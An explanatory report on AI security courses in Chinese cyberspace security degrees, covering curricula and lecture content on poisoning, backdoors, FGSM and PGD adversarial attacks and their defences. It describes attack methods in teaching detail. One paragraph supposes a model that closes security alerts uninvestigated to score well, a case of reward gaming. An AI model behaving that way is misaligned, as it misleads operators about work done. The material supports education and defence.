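# AI security courses in Chinese cyberspace security degrees

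## What is a cyberspace security degree in China, and what does it mean by AI security?

Cyberspace security (网络空间安全) is a Chinese academic discipline that covers cryptography and the protection of computer systems, networks, data and online content. Hainan University's *Graduate Program* page describes it as the study of threats to information and defences against them at every stage, from generation through transmission to storage. Chinese universities award bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in the subject. Some now include a course titled 人工智能安全, usually translated as "AI security", in which students mostly learn how attackers fool, corrupt or copy machine-learning models and how engineers defend them.

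The same Chinese title can also mean "AI safety". In English-language research, that phrase also covers a different problem called alignment, which is making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, even when nobody is attacking it. Whether cyberspace security students study alignment depends largely on how their university interprets the title. Universities have a lot of freedom here because of how the government set up the discipline.

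### The discipline and its two codes

In June 2015 the Academic Degrees Committee of the State Council and the Ministry of Education made cyberspace security a "first-level discipline". Sichuan University, one of the first universities with the right to award doctorates in the subject, gives that date in its own account. So does *Jiangsu universities add PhD programs on cyber security* (2016), a notice on the provincial education site 江苏留学网 about five Jiangsu universities that had just received the same right. (One of the five was a military institution, PLA University of Science and Technology.)

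"First-level" is an administrative rank. Under the government's rules for the graduate catalogue, the *研究生教育学科专业目录管理办法*, the state uses first-level disciplines as a basis for deciding which universities may award which research degrees. A field without the rank has to be placed within another discipline. Once a field has the rank, an approved university can admit and examine doctoral students in that field and set up its own subdivisions, or second-level disciplines. The education ministry's admissions code book, *研究生招生学科、专业代码册* (2022), explains that newly added disciplines have no standard national list of subdivisions, unlike older ones. Two master's students with the same new discipline on their diplomas may therefore have studied rather different things.

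The 2015 decision therefore created a name and a right to grant degrees, but no common syllabus. *Suggestions on cyber security talents cultivation*, an article from December 2015, still treats the curriculum and how the new discipline differs from existing ones as open questions.

Cyberspace security has the code 0839 in the graduate catalogue. The first two digits stand for engineering, and the code puts the subject at the same level as computer science and technology (0812) and software engineering (0835). The bachelor's degree has the code 080911TK, which comes from a separate catalogue where 0809 is the class of computing majors. Administratively, cyberspace security is therefore a computing major at bachelor's level but an independent discipline at master's level.

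The ministry explains the two letters in its catalogue of undergraduate majors, the *普通高等学校本科专业目录* (2025). T marks a "special" major, which serves particular economic or social needs, while a basic major has a mature academic foundation and fairly steady demand. K marks a major that touches national security or a special industry, and the state controls which universities may offer it. Beijing Institute of Technology (北京理工大学, 2019), for instance, filed a formal application to offer the degree, which it described as a four-year bachelor's in engineering, in the computing class.

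Information security (信息安全) is a separate, older undergraduate major. Shandong University opened its information security major in 2002, thirteen years before the discipline of cyberspace security existed, and added a cyberspace security major in 2018, when it founded a school for the subject. This history comes from *网络空间安全专业培养方案* (2024), the university's current plan for its cyberspace security degree. Counting only degrees under 080911TK will probably miss some students who learn similar material under the older name.

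### What the degrees contain

Since there is no national list of subdivisions, one university has to serve as the example. Sun Yat-sen University's *2025年学术学位硕士培养方案* (2025), its plan for the master's degree under 0839, has five research directions:

- foundations of cyberspace security
- cryptography and its applications
- network and system security
- information content security
- application and data security, together with the security of emerging information technologies

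Most of this would be familiar in a computer security department anywhere. Content security (内容安全) means detecting and blocking text, images or other output that is unlawful or that the authorities judge harmful. At Sun Yat-sen it is a separate direction, alongside cryptography. Liaoning University's *网络空间安全* plan for the bachelor's degree also includes it, listing cryptography, network security, system security and information content security as the knowledge graduates should have. The university advertises two specialities: online public opinion analysis, and network attack and defence.

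None of Sun Yat-sen University's five directions is devoted to AI. The subject fits most naturally under "emerging information technologies", and it overlaps with content security when a model produces the text. The school lists "AI and cognitive security" among its research areas. Its master's students can choose electives in deep learning, machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing, but the course table has no course titled "AI security".

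Training plans (培养方案) are the main public record of what a degree requires. Each is a programme's official statement of its aims, courses, credits and semesters. Shandong University's plan is fairly typical. It requires 174.5 credits over four years and sets twelve graduation requirements, from engineering knowledge to lifelong learning. It ends with a matrix in which the school rates how strongly each course supports each requirement (high, medium or low). AI security is a three-credit core course in the sixth semester, with 32 hours of lectures, 32 hours of practical work and an examination. Machine learning is an elective in the fifth semester, so on paper a student could take the compulsory course on protecting AI systems without having taken machine learning.

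A training plan gives a course's place in the degree and its weight, but very little about what the lecturer teaches each week. Finding that out requires syllabuses, slides and textbooks.

### The world-class school scheme

The government followed the 2015 decision with funding and recognition for cybersecurity schools. In June 2016 the party's central internet office issued an eight-article policy document, *Opinions on Discipline Development and Talent Training for Cybersecurity* (2016). In August 2017 the same office and the education ministry launched a project to build "world-class cybersecurity schools" (一流网络安全学院), citing the 2016 policy as part of the basis for it. The founding notice, *Management Methods for the Demonstration Project for Building World-Class Cybersecurity Colleges* (2017), sets the project's period as 2017 to 2027. According to the introduction to the notice's English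 translation, the project lets cybersecurity undergraduates enter the chosen schools without the usual graduate entrance examination and arranges government and private funding.

In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University counted eleven universities with the designation. There were sixteen by the time Shandong University wrote its 2024 plan, and Shandong had been selected in both 2019 and 2024.

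CSET compared the eleven Chinese schools with twenty American universities that hold a federal certificate in cyber operations. Eight of the Chinese schools had classes in AI or machine learning in their cybersecurity degrees. Only one of the American universities did, and its class was optional. This doesn't show that Chinese cybersecurity students learn AI security, because a machine learning class may not cover attacks on models. Much of CSET's interest was in graduates who could build AI-enabled security tools, though it also mentioned the secure deployment of AI systems.

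### One word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, security is mostly about adversaries, while safety is about harm that can happen without one. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives the examples of a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but that a hacker could take over remotely, and a medical AI system that keeps its data secure but is unsafe because of built-in bias. Chinese writers can make this distinction only with extra words, and translators have to choose between the two English terms. The national standards committee TC260 wrote a white paper on *anquan* standards for AI, and CSET published a translation titled *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019), although the translator's note describes the contents as "AI security and AI safety" standards. The same committee later used "safety"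 in the English name of another document, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). A course's title is therefore weak evidence of whether it covers safety, security or both.

A course on 人工智能安全 can cover three different subjects. The first is attacks on AI systems, such as slightly altering a road sign so that a car's vision system misreads it. The second is the use of AI for security, such as detecting malware or intrusions. The third is harm caused by AI models or their use, including biased decisions, accidents, fraud and, in the extreme case, a system that people can no longer correct or stop.

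Lecturers mix these freely. Ji's *人工智能安全*, a set of slides for a Zhejiang University course on the security of connected devices, opens with AI as a help to security, citing machine learning that detects scam telephone calls with about 90% accuracy and Google's spam and phishing filters, which have a recognition rate of 99.9%. It then covers security problems that AI causes, starting with a car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a green light. The outline goes on to data poisoning, adversarial examples, model theft, large models and defences. AI for security serves as an introduction to the main subject, attacks on AI systems. Harm that a model causes without being attacked has no heading of its own, though some of it could come up under large models.

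### Fang Binxing's division

Fang Binxing (方滨兴), a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who published the book *人工智能安全* in 2020, is the best-known person associated with a three-part division in these works. *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略* (Fang, Shi and Wang, 2021), a paper on AI-enabled cyberattacks, cites the book with the English title "Artificial intelligence safety and security", using both "safety" and "security" for the one Chinese word 安全.

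Fang's English terms for the three subjects above appear in the publisher's description of a later volume he edited, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety* (2025). It lists "AI for security, AI security and AI safety", which match AI as a tool, AI as a victim and AI as a source of harm. One chapter, *AI Security* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, with Fang among the co-authors), uses "AI intrinsic security", or AI security for short, for the vulnerabilities inside an AI system. It covers vulnerabilities in the system's data, software framework, algorithm, model and operation. The closing chapter, *The Future of AI Security* by Gu and Fang, uses "AI safety threats" as a separate expression.

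The 2020 Chinese book may well contain this division. Its publisher, Publishing House of Electronics Industry, also holds the copyright in the English volume, which suggests that the English volume grew out of the Chinese one. But that does not show that the Chinese book used the same three terms. Fang is a prominent user of the division, though there is no evidence here that he was the first to draw it.

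His work did reach other teaching material. A later textbook, also titled *人工智能安全*, cites the 2020 book and an article from the same year in which Fang set out his view of the field. Its bibliography covers attacks on models, defences against them, ethics, governance and the labour market. It also includes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, two standard works on AI systems that pursue the wrong objective, so at least some Chinese authors who write under this title know that literature. Fang himself seems to move towards the same subject in the 2025 volume, which analyses the "artificial intelligence actant" and a "hoop" to keep it safe. This sounds closer to restraining an autonomous machine than to defending an image classifier.

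### Alignment, and a failure without an attacker

Suppose a company trains a model to investigate its security alerts, but scores the model by how few alerts remain open at the end of the day. The model learns to close alerts without investigating them, because that is the quickest way to a good score. This is a failure of alignment, in which the model pursues the wrong goal because its score was a poor measure of what the company wanted. Nobody has tampered with the training data, stolen the model or sent it a malicious prompt, and each part of the system works as its engineers built it.

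An attacker could produce nearly the same behaviour by corrupting the training data so that the model closes alerts from one particular address when it should investigate them. The defender can then write a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and can change, and what the attacker wants. The defender can also check where the data came from or search for the trigger. In the company's own case, these checks would find nothing wrong, and the remedy is a better measure of what the company wants or some way of noticing that the model has learned something else.

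In Fang's terms, alignment is only one part of AI safety. Biased lending decisions, forged videos and chatbot-assisted fraud are all harms done by AI, and some of them are hard to classify even in English. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* treats it as difficult to decide whether a given misuse is a safety failure or a security failure. A lecturer could spend several weeks on such harms without asking what goal a model has learned.

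## How many of these degrees teach AI security, and is it compulsory?

Most Chinese universities with a cybersecurity major probably now offer a course on AI security, and in most cases it is probably an elective. The first claim is based on a press summary of a 2025 report, and it is unclear what the summary's main figure means. The second is based on a handful of training plans. Of the five universities whose bachelor's plans show whether the course is compulsory, only Shandong University requires it.

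### CSET's count in 2021

In the CSET report *China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline*, Cary (2021) found that eight of the eleven world-class schools taught AI or machine learning, a broader category than AI security. Cary gave a school a "yes" if its cybersecurity students had at least one such class. Shandong University got a "no" in the main table, and Cary marked Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the PLA Strategic Support Force Information Engineering University, a military institution, "inaccessible".

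A "yes" in this table could mean several things. Xidian University had two optional undergraduate courses, one in machine learning and one in AI and big data management. Southeast University had one optional research class, open to students from undergraduate to doctoral level. Beihang University had a class only for doctoral students and apparently nothing for undergraduates. For Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, the appendix describes research concentrations that mix AI with network security but doesn't name a class.

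Very few of these classes joined AI and security, at least by title. Cary names three:

- AI安全及应用 ("AI security and its applications"), at Wuhan University
- 人工智能与安全分析 ("AI and security analysis"), also at Wuhan
- 人工智能技术及其安全应用 ("AI technology and its security applications"), the doctoral class at Beihang

Only the first title is clearly about AI security. The Beihang title sounds more like AI for security, meaning the use of machine learning for defence. The University of Science and Technology of China counted as a "yes" even though it had no class combining AI and security. Its students could study each subject separately, and one of its professors, Dai Lirong, was researching attacks and defences in deep learning. The count therefore falls from eight of the eleven universities to two if a class has to combine AI with security, and perhaps to one if it has to be about protecting AI systems.

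Even these smaller numbers are uncertain. Wuhan's course catalogue was also inaccessible, and Cary found the university's two classes on their instructors' web pages. Searching staff pages at the other schools might have turned up more.

The main table has "no" for Shandong, but the appendix lists one machine learning class for undergraduates and graduates. If the appendix is right, all nine schools that Cary could assess had a class of some kind. This would matter little for AI security, since Shandong's was a general machine learning class.

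Cary also suggested that AI classes were optional, but he meant that schools did not need them to be designated world-class. The government does not publish its criteria for the designation, and Cary reasoned that it could not be requiring AI classes if some designated schools had none. A university could still have made its own AI class compulsory for students.

### The national figure for 2025

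On 16 September 2025, an education and examination centre under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology joined other bodies in releasing a report on the cybersecurity workforce, *AI时代网络安全产业人才发展报告(2025)*. According to the report's figures, as relayed in CCTV News' *全球网络安全人才缺口达480万 高校应如何培养?* (2025), 792 universities had a cybersecurity major, and 65.9% of them had "newly added" (新增) AI security courses in 2025, up 15 percentage points on the year before. Applied to all 792, that percentage gives about 522 universities.

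It isn't clear whether the 65.9% figure for 2025 covers only universities that added a course that year or all those that had one by then. If 65.9% added a course in 2025 and 50.9% added one in 2024, at least a sixth must have added AI security courses in both years, because the two shares total almost 117%. A university can add a second course, but I would not expect so many to do so. It seems more likely that 65.9% is the share that had a course by 2025. In that case the share rose from about half to about two thirds in a year, a gain of roughly 119 universities if the total stayed the same.

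CCTV News does not mention who took part in the survey, how many replied or what counted as an AI security course. Some of the other figures, such as the 52.4% of institutions with "sufficient" internships and practical projects, look like answers to a questionnaire. If the 65.9% comes from the same questionnaire, it may describe only the universities that replied, and those with a new course to report may have been more willing to reply.

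The definition could also be very loose. In the same summary, 97% of people working in the field had received training related to AI security. That is hard to believe if the training was about adversarial examples and data poisoning, but much easier to believe if a short company briefing on using chatbots counted. A loose definition for workplace training doesn't prove that the one for university courses was loose too, but it is a reason for caution.

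The 792 universities are probably a wider group than those awarding the bachelor's degree in cyberspace security. They make up 27.1% of all institutions, which implies a total of about 2,920, almost certainly including vocational colleges. The summary also uses the phrase 网络安全专业 ("cybersecurity majors"), which is looser than the degree's official name and could include information security and other related majors.

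The summary gives only indirect evidence on whether the courses are compulsory. The report recommends that universities make the security of large models part of their compulsory courses, which suggests that most do not already do so.

### What the training plans require

Training plans are better evidence on this question. The six bachelor's plans compared here include Shandong University's 2024 plan. Beijing Institute of Technology's *2024版网络空间安全专业培养方案* (2024) and its successor, *2025级网络空间安全专业培养方案* (2025), show how one university's requirements changed over a year. Harbin Institute of Technology's *网络空间安全专业本科生培养方案* (undated) and Hunan University of Technology and Business's *网络空间安全专业培养方案* (2025) are also for cyberspace security degrees. The sixth, Beijing Jiaotong University's *2025 级本科专业培养方案* (2025), is for the older information security major, although a school of cyberspace security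 teaches it.

None of the six plans states a prerequisite for AI security. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent, which is any AI course that all students on the degree must take beforehand.

| University and year of plan | Course title | Status | Credits | Hours (theory + practice) | Semester | Compulsory AI course beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong University, 2024 | 人工智能安全 | Compulsory | 3 | 64 (32 + 32) | 6 | None |
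| Beijing Institute of Technology, 2024 and 2025 | 人工智能安全实践 | Elective | 1.5 | 24 (8 + 16) | 6 | Yes, semesters 1 and 5 |
| Beijing Institute of Technology, 2024 and 2025 | 人工智能安全 | Elective, preparation for graduate study | 2 | 32 (no split given) | 8 | Yes, semesters 1 and 5 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, undated | 人工智能安全 | Elective | 2 | 32 (no split given) | 6 | None for all students |
| Hunan University of Technology and Business, 2025 | 人工智能与安全 | Elective | 2 | 32 (24 + 8) | 5 or 6 | Yes, first year |
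| Beijing Jiaotong University, 2025 (information security) | 人工智能安全 | Elective | 2 | 32 (24 + 8) | 6 | Yes, semester 2 and the following summer |

The course titles are nearly the same. 人工智能安全实践 means "AI security practice", while Hunan's 人工智能与安全 means "AI and security", which could more easily include using AI as a security tool. Students usually take the course in their third year, after studying networks, operating systems and programming.

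It is also a small part of the degree. Shandong's three credits are about 1.7% of the total that a student needs, and a single course at any of the other four universities is between 1% and 1.4%. At Beijing Jiaotong University, cryptography and computer and network security are compulsory courses of four credits each, twice the size of the AI security elective. Shandong University treats the subject more generously, giving AI security the same credits and total hours as network security. (Introductory cryptography still gets four credits.)

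Shandong's plan also includes a matrix that links courses to graduation requirements. In it, AI security has three "high" ratings, for engineering knowledge and for research. It has no rating under society or professional conduct, while the course on cybersecurity law has one under society. The school therefore doesn't rely on the AI security course to cover social questions, though a lecturer may well discuss them.

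Shandong was the only school marked "no" in CSET's main table, but it is now the only one here with a compulsory course. It may have changed its degree considerably in three years, but the two results are not directly comparable because CSET's own account of the university is contradictory.

### How easy is it to avoid an elective?

Electives in these plans vary widely in how optional they are. At Beijing Jiaotong University, information security students take six credits from four two-credit courses, which means taking three of the four. They can skip AI security only by taking the other three: software security analysis, software system design, and big data security and privacy. If students chose at random, three quarters of them would take AI security, so the course is closer to compulsory than its label suggests.

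The same school also runs a double degree in the technology and management of protecting official secrets. AI security is an elective there too, with the same credits and hours, but students pick six credits from a technical group that offers sixteen, so they can avoid the course much more easily.

Hunan University of Technology and Business offers fifteen two-credit electives, of which students must take five. AI and security is one of them, alongside courses such as penetration testing, digital forensics, reverse engineering and blockchain. The university advertises the degree as built on two combinations, one of which is "network attack and defence plus AI". But students can graduate having taken only the compulsory introduction to AI, because machine learning is also one of the fifteen electives.

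Of these degrees, Harbin Institute of Technology's is the furthest from making AI security compulsory. It has two lists of electives. Students take four credits from the first, which contains five security courses, including cloud security, anonymous communication and cryptography. AI security is in the second, a general list of about seventy courses that also includes smart agriculture, brain–computer interfaces and Java programming. Students need five credits from this list, one of which must come from an international course. The other four are enough for two courses the size of AI security. If students chose at random, about 3% would take it.

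These calculations assume that students choose electives at random. Actual enrolment could be far higher, because AI is fashionable and employers ask for it, or lower where the course has a reputation for difficulty or clashes with another course. The plans contain no enrolment figures. The calculations do show that two universities can both truthfully report an AI security elective when most students take it at one and almost nobody does at the other.

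### One university's plan, a year apart

Beijing Institute of Technology's 2024 and 2025 plans list the same two AI security courses, with the same course codes, credits and hours. The comparison is useful because many universities supposedly "newly added" AI security courses in 2025.

The first, AI security practice, is a project course with eight hours of lectures and sixteen of laboratory work. Students must take two project courses. In 2024 they chose from five, the other four being in electromagnetic security, data security, secure communications, and network attack and defence. The 2025 plan adds a sixth, on the secure design of software systems.

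The new course probably makes AI security only slightly easier to miss, because it runs in the autumn and AI security practice runs in the spring. Both editions advise students to take one project course each semester, so a student who follows this advice chooses from the same three spring courses as before.

The second course, 人工智能安全, is taught in the final semester, alongside the graduation project. The university classes it as preparation for graduate study, and students who take it early are exempt from it later. It is therefore mainly useful to those who plan to stay for a master's degree.

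Apart from the sixth project course, the only substantive change in 2025 is a note making extracurricular activities part of student assessment. Both editions list network attack and defence twice in the summary of electives, once under the code that the timetable gives to electromagnetic security, which looks like a mistake. The university seems to have reused the old plan with light edits, which is probably common.

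If the national figure counts only courses added in 2025, it should not include Beijing Institute of Technology on the basis of these two courses, or Shandong University, whose course was in its 2024 plan. Guangdong Polytechnic Normal University's book of syllabuses for the degree, *网络空间安全专业课程教学大纲（2023 版）* (2023), lists 人工智能安全 (AI security) among the professional courses in its contents, but the list does not show whether the course is compulsory. These cases show that some universities had such courses before 2025, and a count of new courses would leave them out unless they had added another. Three universities are too few to establish what the national report meant.

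### Preparation and practical work

Students' preparation for AI security differs considerably between universities. Beijing Institute of Technology requires a two-credit course in AI fundamentals in the semester before the project course, and an introductory course in the first year. Beijing Jiaotong University requires three credits of AI fundamentals and applications in the second semester, then a one-credit programming course in the summer. Hunan has a two-credit introductory course in the first year.

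Since machine learning is only an elective at Shandong, lecturers there may have to spend some of the AI security course explaining how a model learns. At Harbin, an introduction to AI is in one of three groups of foundation courses, and students are advised to choose one group. Someone who picks the electronics or physics group could take the AI security elective without having taken the introduction.

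The share of practical work varies just as much. It takes up two thirds of the project course at Beijing Institute of Technology, half of the course at Shandong and a quarter at Beijing Jiaotong and Hunan. A quarter is eight hours, or perhaps four laboratory sessions, which is enough for little more than running a few prepared attacks on a small model.

Miao Chunyu, who heads a cybersecurity college at Hangzhou Dianzi University, told CCTV News that universities still lack practical training in cybersecurity, which he regards as adversarial by nature. He was talking about cybersecurity degrees in general, but the eight-hour courses suggest that AI security may have the same problem.

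### Limits of the sample

One of these five universities makes the course compulsory, and several well-known ones have made it an elective instead. The plans are a convenience sample, so they can't be used to estimate what share of degrees nationwide include the course or require it. They come from universities that put detailed documents online, and a plan containing the words 人工智能安全 is easier to find than one without them.

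Some degrees, such as Sun Yat-sen University's master's, have no course titled AI security but may still cover the subject. Zhejiang University's slides on AI security, for instance, belong to a course on the security of connected devices, so a search of course titles would miss them.

A degree plan can also list a course years before students take it. Beijing Institute of Technology's 2024 plan covers students who entered that year, and they will not reach their sixth semester until spring 2027. The 2025 entrants will reach it in spring 2028. If a university first added a third-year course in its plan for 2025 entrants, no one will take it under that plan before the 2027–28 academic year, although older students may have taken a similar course under an earlier plan.

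## What do students learn about attacking and defending models?

Students of AI security mostly learn how attackers corrupt, fool or copy a model, and then how the same ideas apply to large language models. They spend less time on defences, at least in the lectures at Zhejiang University.

The 2026 edition of Ji's slides for those lectures runs to 121 slides, an unusually full record of how one lecturer teaches the subject. Ji Xiaoyu is a professor of electrical engineering, according to the rules of the course's student contest, so a lecturer in a cyberspace security school might well choose other examples. But the attacks are standard, and Huawei's *AI安全白皮书* ("AI security white paper", 2018) covers much the same list. An autumn 2026 seminar at Swarthmore, a college in the United States, also expects students to reproduce a classic attack, and lists evasion (adversarial examples), poisoning,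 membership inference and model extraction.

### Threat models

Ji starts by asking what could go wrong with a classifier that reads handwritten digits, and uses it to introduce three kinds of attack. In data poisoning, someone deliberately labels an 8 as a 6 in the training data. In an adversarial example, noise added to the picture makes the classifier read an 8 as a 6. In what Ji calls reverse engineering (逆向工程攻击), which includes model theft, a user keeps querying the classifier to work out its parameters, or even its training set.

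A threat model makes each question precise enough to test. Ji lists four things an attacker might know: the task, the type of model, settings such as the number of layers, and the training set. The attacker knows all four in a white-box attack, some in a grey-box attack and none in a black-box attack. People also use "black-box" for an attacker who can see only the model's outputs, which is usually all that someone paying for access to an online model can see.

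An attacker's options depend as much on timing as on knowledge. During training, an attacker can change what the model learns. Once the trained model is in use, the attacker can only choose its inputs, watch its outputs or interfere with the sensors that feed it.

Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack is meant to cause one particular error, such as classifying a given 8 as a 5, while an indiscriminate attack succeeds if the 8 is classified as anything else. An availability attack is meant to cause so many errors that the model becomes unusable. Ji distinguishes all three from exploratory attacks, which extract information without changing the model's answers.

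Cybersecurity students will already know confidentiality, integrity and availability as the standard properties that a secure system protects. Ji sorts the attacks by the property they break, in a summary that he marks "important":

| Attack | When | What the attacker needs | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | A way to alter the training data; any level of knowledge | Integrity and availability |
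| Adversarial examples | Run time | Usually full or partial knowledge of the model | Availability |
| Reverse engineering | Run time | Only the ability to query the model | Confidentiality |

Under Ji's definitions, adversarial examples threaten availability, even though a fooled model keeps running. By integrity he means that nobody has tampered with the model, and an adversarial example leaves it unchanged. By availability he means that the model works normally and stably, and a model that misreads a stop sign isn't working normally. Wang Chen, a master's student at Beijing Institute of Technology, presented the same three properties in a 2020 seminar talk, *人工智能系统安全综述*, so the scheme isn't new in Chinese teaching.

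### Data poisoning and backdoors

The simplest case of poisoning has one feature and two classes. Class A has training points at 1, 2 and 3, and class B has them at 7, 8 and 9. A nearest-centroid classifier averages each class, which gives 2 and 8, and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average. The boundary is halfway between them, at 5, so the classifier assigns a test point at 6 to B.

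An attacker adds three points at 10 and labels them A. The average of A becomes (1 + 2 + 3 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 6 = 6, which moves the boundary to 7, so the classifier assigns the test point, 6, to class A. The attacker has not changed the test point or the classifier's code. Two false points would have been enough, because they would have moved the boundary to 6.6.

Three points out of nine is a large share of the data, and a real attacker would usually control less. Huawei cites an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on a model that recommends doses of medicine. With 8% malicious data, the attackers changed the recommended dose by more than 75% for over half the patients.

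In Ji's example, the attacker targets a spam filter and needs no access to its training set. The attacker sends ordinary emails from an address the filter has blacklisted, so the filter marks them as spam. At its next update, the filter learns that ordinary wording is a sign of spam and starts to block ordinary emails from other people.

Deep neural networks tolerate some bad data, according to Ji, but they also memorise it, which makes backdoors possible. An attacker can add a small dot to some pictures of a 6 and label them as 1. A network trained on these pictures still reads a normal 6 correctly, so it passes an ordinary accuracy test, but it reads a 6 with the dot as a 1. The dot is a trigger that the attacker can use at any time. Ji also cites *BadNets*, in which a yellow square on a stop sign makes a model classify the sign as a speed limit sign.

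Backdoors in neural networks are hard to find by inspection. A programmer reading an ordinary program's source code may notice a suspicious instruction, but a neural network, as Huawei points out, consists only of parameters. The defender has to guess what the trigger might look like or search for parts of the network that behave strangely.

### What defences against poisoning cost

Ji teaches two defences. The first is to remove unusual points from the training data and retrain the model. The second is to change the training objective to account for outliers and suspected false labels, which requires estimating the number of outliers in advance. Ji warns that both defences can lower accuracy even when there is no attacker.

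In the nearest-centroid example, the defender could remove every point labelled A that is closer to B's average than to A's. With three false points at 10, A's average is 6 and B's is 8, so the filter removes the false points and keeps the genuine ones, and the boundary returns to 5.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add four points at 6 instead. The average of A rises to about 4.3, which is close enough to the false points that the filter keeps them, and the boundary moves to about 6.1. The test point at 6 is in class A again. Ji makes the same objection to data cleaning in general, since an attacker who knows the defence can design poisoned samples that don't look like outliers.

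If nobody is attacking and class A really does have a fourth member at 6, class A's average is 3 and the correct boundary is 5.5. The filter removes the point at 6 because it is nearer to class B's average of 8 than to 3, which moves the boundary back to 5. Any genuine member of A between 5 and 5.5 is then misclassified as B, so the filter that protects against attacks also causes errors on unusual but legitimate data.

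Huawei also suggests training several models on different parts of the data and combining their answers, so that a few poisoned points affect only some of the models. This requires more training and leaves less data for each model. Against backdoors, Huawei recommends filtering inputs that might contain a trigger, or pruning, which means removing neurons that the model doesn't need for its normal work. The defender has to prune enough to remove the backdoor without pruning so much that it damages the model.

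Some poisoned samples are hard to filter out because their labels match their content. Wang Pengbo, Chen Sizhe and Huang Xiaolin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe an attack that uses such samples in *第一类投毒攻击及其特征分析* (2025). The attack caused errors in common image models such as ResNet50 and VGG16, and it got past the main existing defences they tested. They were testing their own attack, so independent results would be more convincing, but checking for wrong labels clearly isn't a complete defence.

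### Adversarial examples

To make an adversarial example, the attacker changes the model's input and leaves the training data alone. For example, a classifier might multiply three features by the weights 2, −3 and 1, add the results and answer "yes" if the total is above zero. The input (1, 0.5, 0.2) gives a total of 2 − 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the classifier answers "yes".

The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.2. To lower the score, the attacker lowers the first and third features, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. The new input, (0.8, 0.7, 0), scores 1.6 − 2.1 + 0 = −0.5, so the answer changes to "no".

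Each feature contributes 0.2 times the size of its weight, so the score fell by 0.2 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 1.2. The attacker chose the sign of each change so that every one lowered the score, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size would partly cancel out. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

A neural network isn't linear, but an attacker can treat it as roughly linear close to a given input. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about the input x when the correct label is y. Training changes θ to make the loss smaller. The attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to make the loss larger:

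x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as the pixel's value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε is the size of the change, which was 0.2 in the linear example. This attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and Ji credits it to Goodfellow and colleagues. It is a white-box attack because the attacker needs the model's gradient, but the attacker has to compute it only once.

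Ji also teaches an earlier formulation in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign a chosen wrong label. The attacker has to solve this optimisation problem separately for each picture, so FGSM is much quicker.

### A student's experiment with FGSM

A student at Xidian University's cybersecurity school tried FGSM on handwritten digits in a lab report for the course 智能终端实验 (roughly "smart device experiments", 2023). The student trained a small network for two passes over the data, then attacked it with values of ε from 0 to 0.3. After each step, the code clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1 so that the result was still a valid picture.

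According to the report, accuracy fell by about 4% at ε = 0.05 and was close to random guessing somewhere between 0.25 and 0.3. The changes became noticeable at about 0.15, though a person could still read the digits. Raising ε therefore makes the attack more likely to succeed but also more likely to be noticed.

These figures aren't reliable measurements. The student took the summary from an official tutorial for PyTorch, a machine learning library, and the figures seem to come from there too. The code also attacks the training pictures but calls them the test set, and it omits a rescaling step that the student used in training. The report is better evidence of what such an exercise involves: running a published attack on a small model, varying one setting and plotting the result. It doesn't cover any defence.

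### Repeated steps and physical attacks

A single large step can miss, because the gradient describes the model accurately only near the starting point. The iterated form of the attack takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The attacker starts from the original picture, x₀ = x. The clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value, so the total change stays within the same limit as before. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Ten steps require ten gradient calculations but usually produce a stronger attack than one step.

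About half of Ji's slides on adversarial examples are about the physical world, and these include his own research. In an attack called Poltergeist, his team aimed sound at a camera's image stabiliser. Sound can make the stabiliser's motion sensor register movement when the camera is still, and the stabiliser then blurs the picture by compensating for it. In the team's examples, an object detector missed one car and mistook another for a pedestrian.

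In other examples on the slides, researchers fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and used a laser to make a camera system identify a red traffic light as green. Physical attacks are harder than changes to a digital file because the attacker may not know the model and a sticker has to work from different distances and angles. Huawei also notes that a physical perturbation has to still work after scaling, cropping, rotation and added noise.

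### Adversarial training and its costs

The main defence that Ji teaches is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Mathematically, it is a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ is larger than ε in size

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ to a given input that does the most damage. The outer part is the developer's problem of finding parameters θ that minimize the average damage over the data, where E denotes the average. For a neural network, nobody can solve the inner part exactly in reasonable time, so developers usually approximate it with PGD.

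Ji gives a simpler version that combines the loss on clean inputs with the loss on FGSM examples:

αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x′, y)

Here α is the weight that the developer gives to clean data, rather than a step size as before. The slide omits the first J, although the caption describes that term as the model's original loss. Ji then lists models that researchers trained with PGD on handwritten digits and small colour pictures.

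Adversarial training takes a lot of computing time. With a ten-step attack, each training update needs about ten extra gradient calculations, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. It can also reduce accuracy, and the linear classifier helps to explain why. The worst attack on that model always lowers a correct score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. A feature that differs only slightly between the classes may be useful on clean data, but an attacker can wipe out the difference. Adversarial training makes the model rely less on such features, so it loses whatever accuracy they provided.

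Huawei claims that adversarial training can improve accuracy because the developer adds more examples, but later warns that retraining causes a considerable "performance loss" (性能损耗). This could mean longer computing time, lower accuracy or both.

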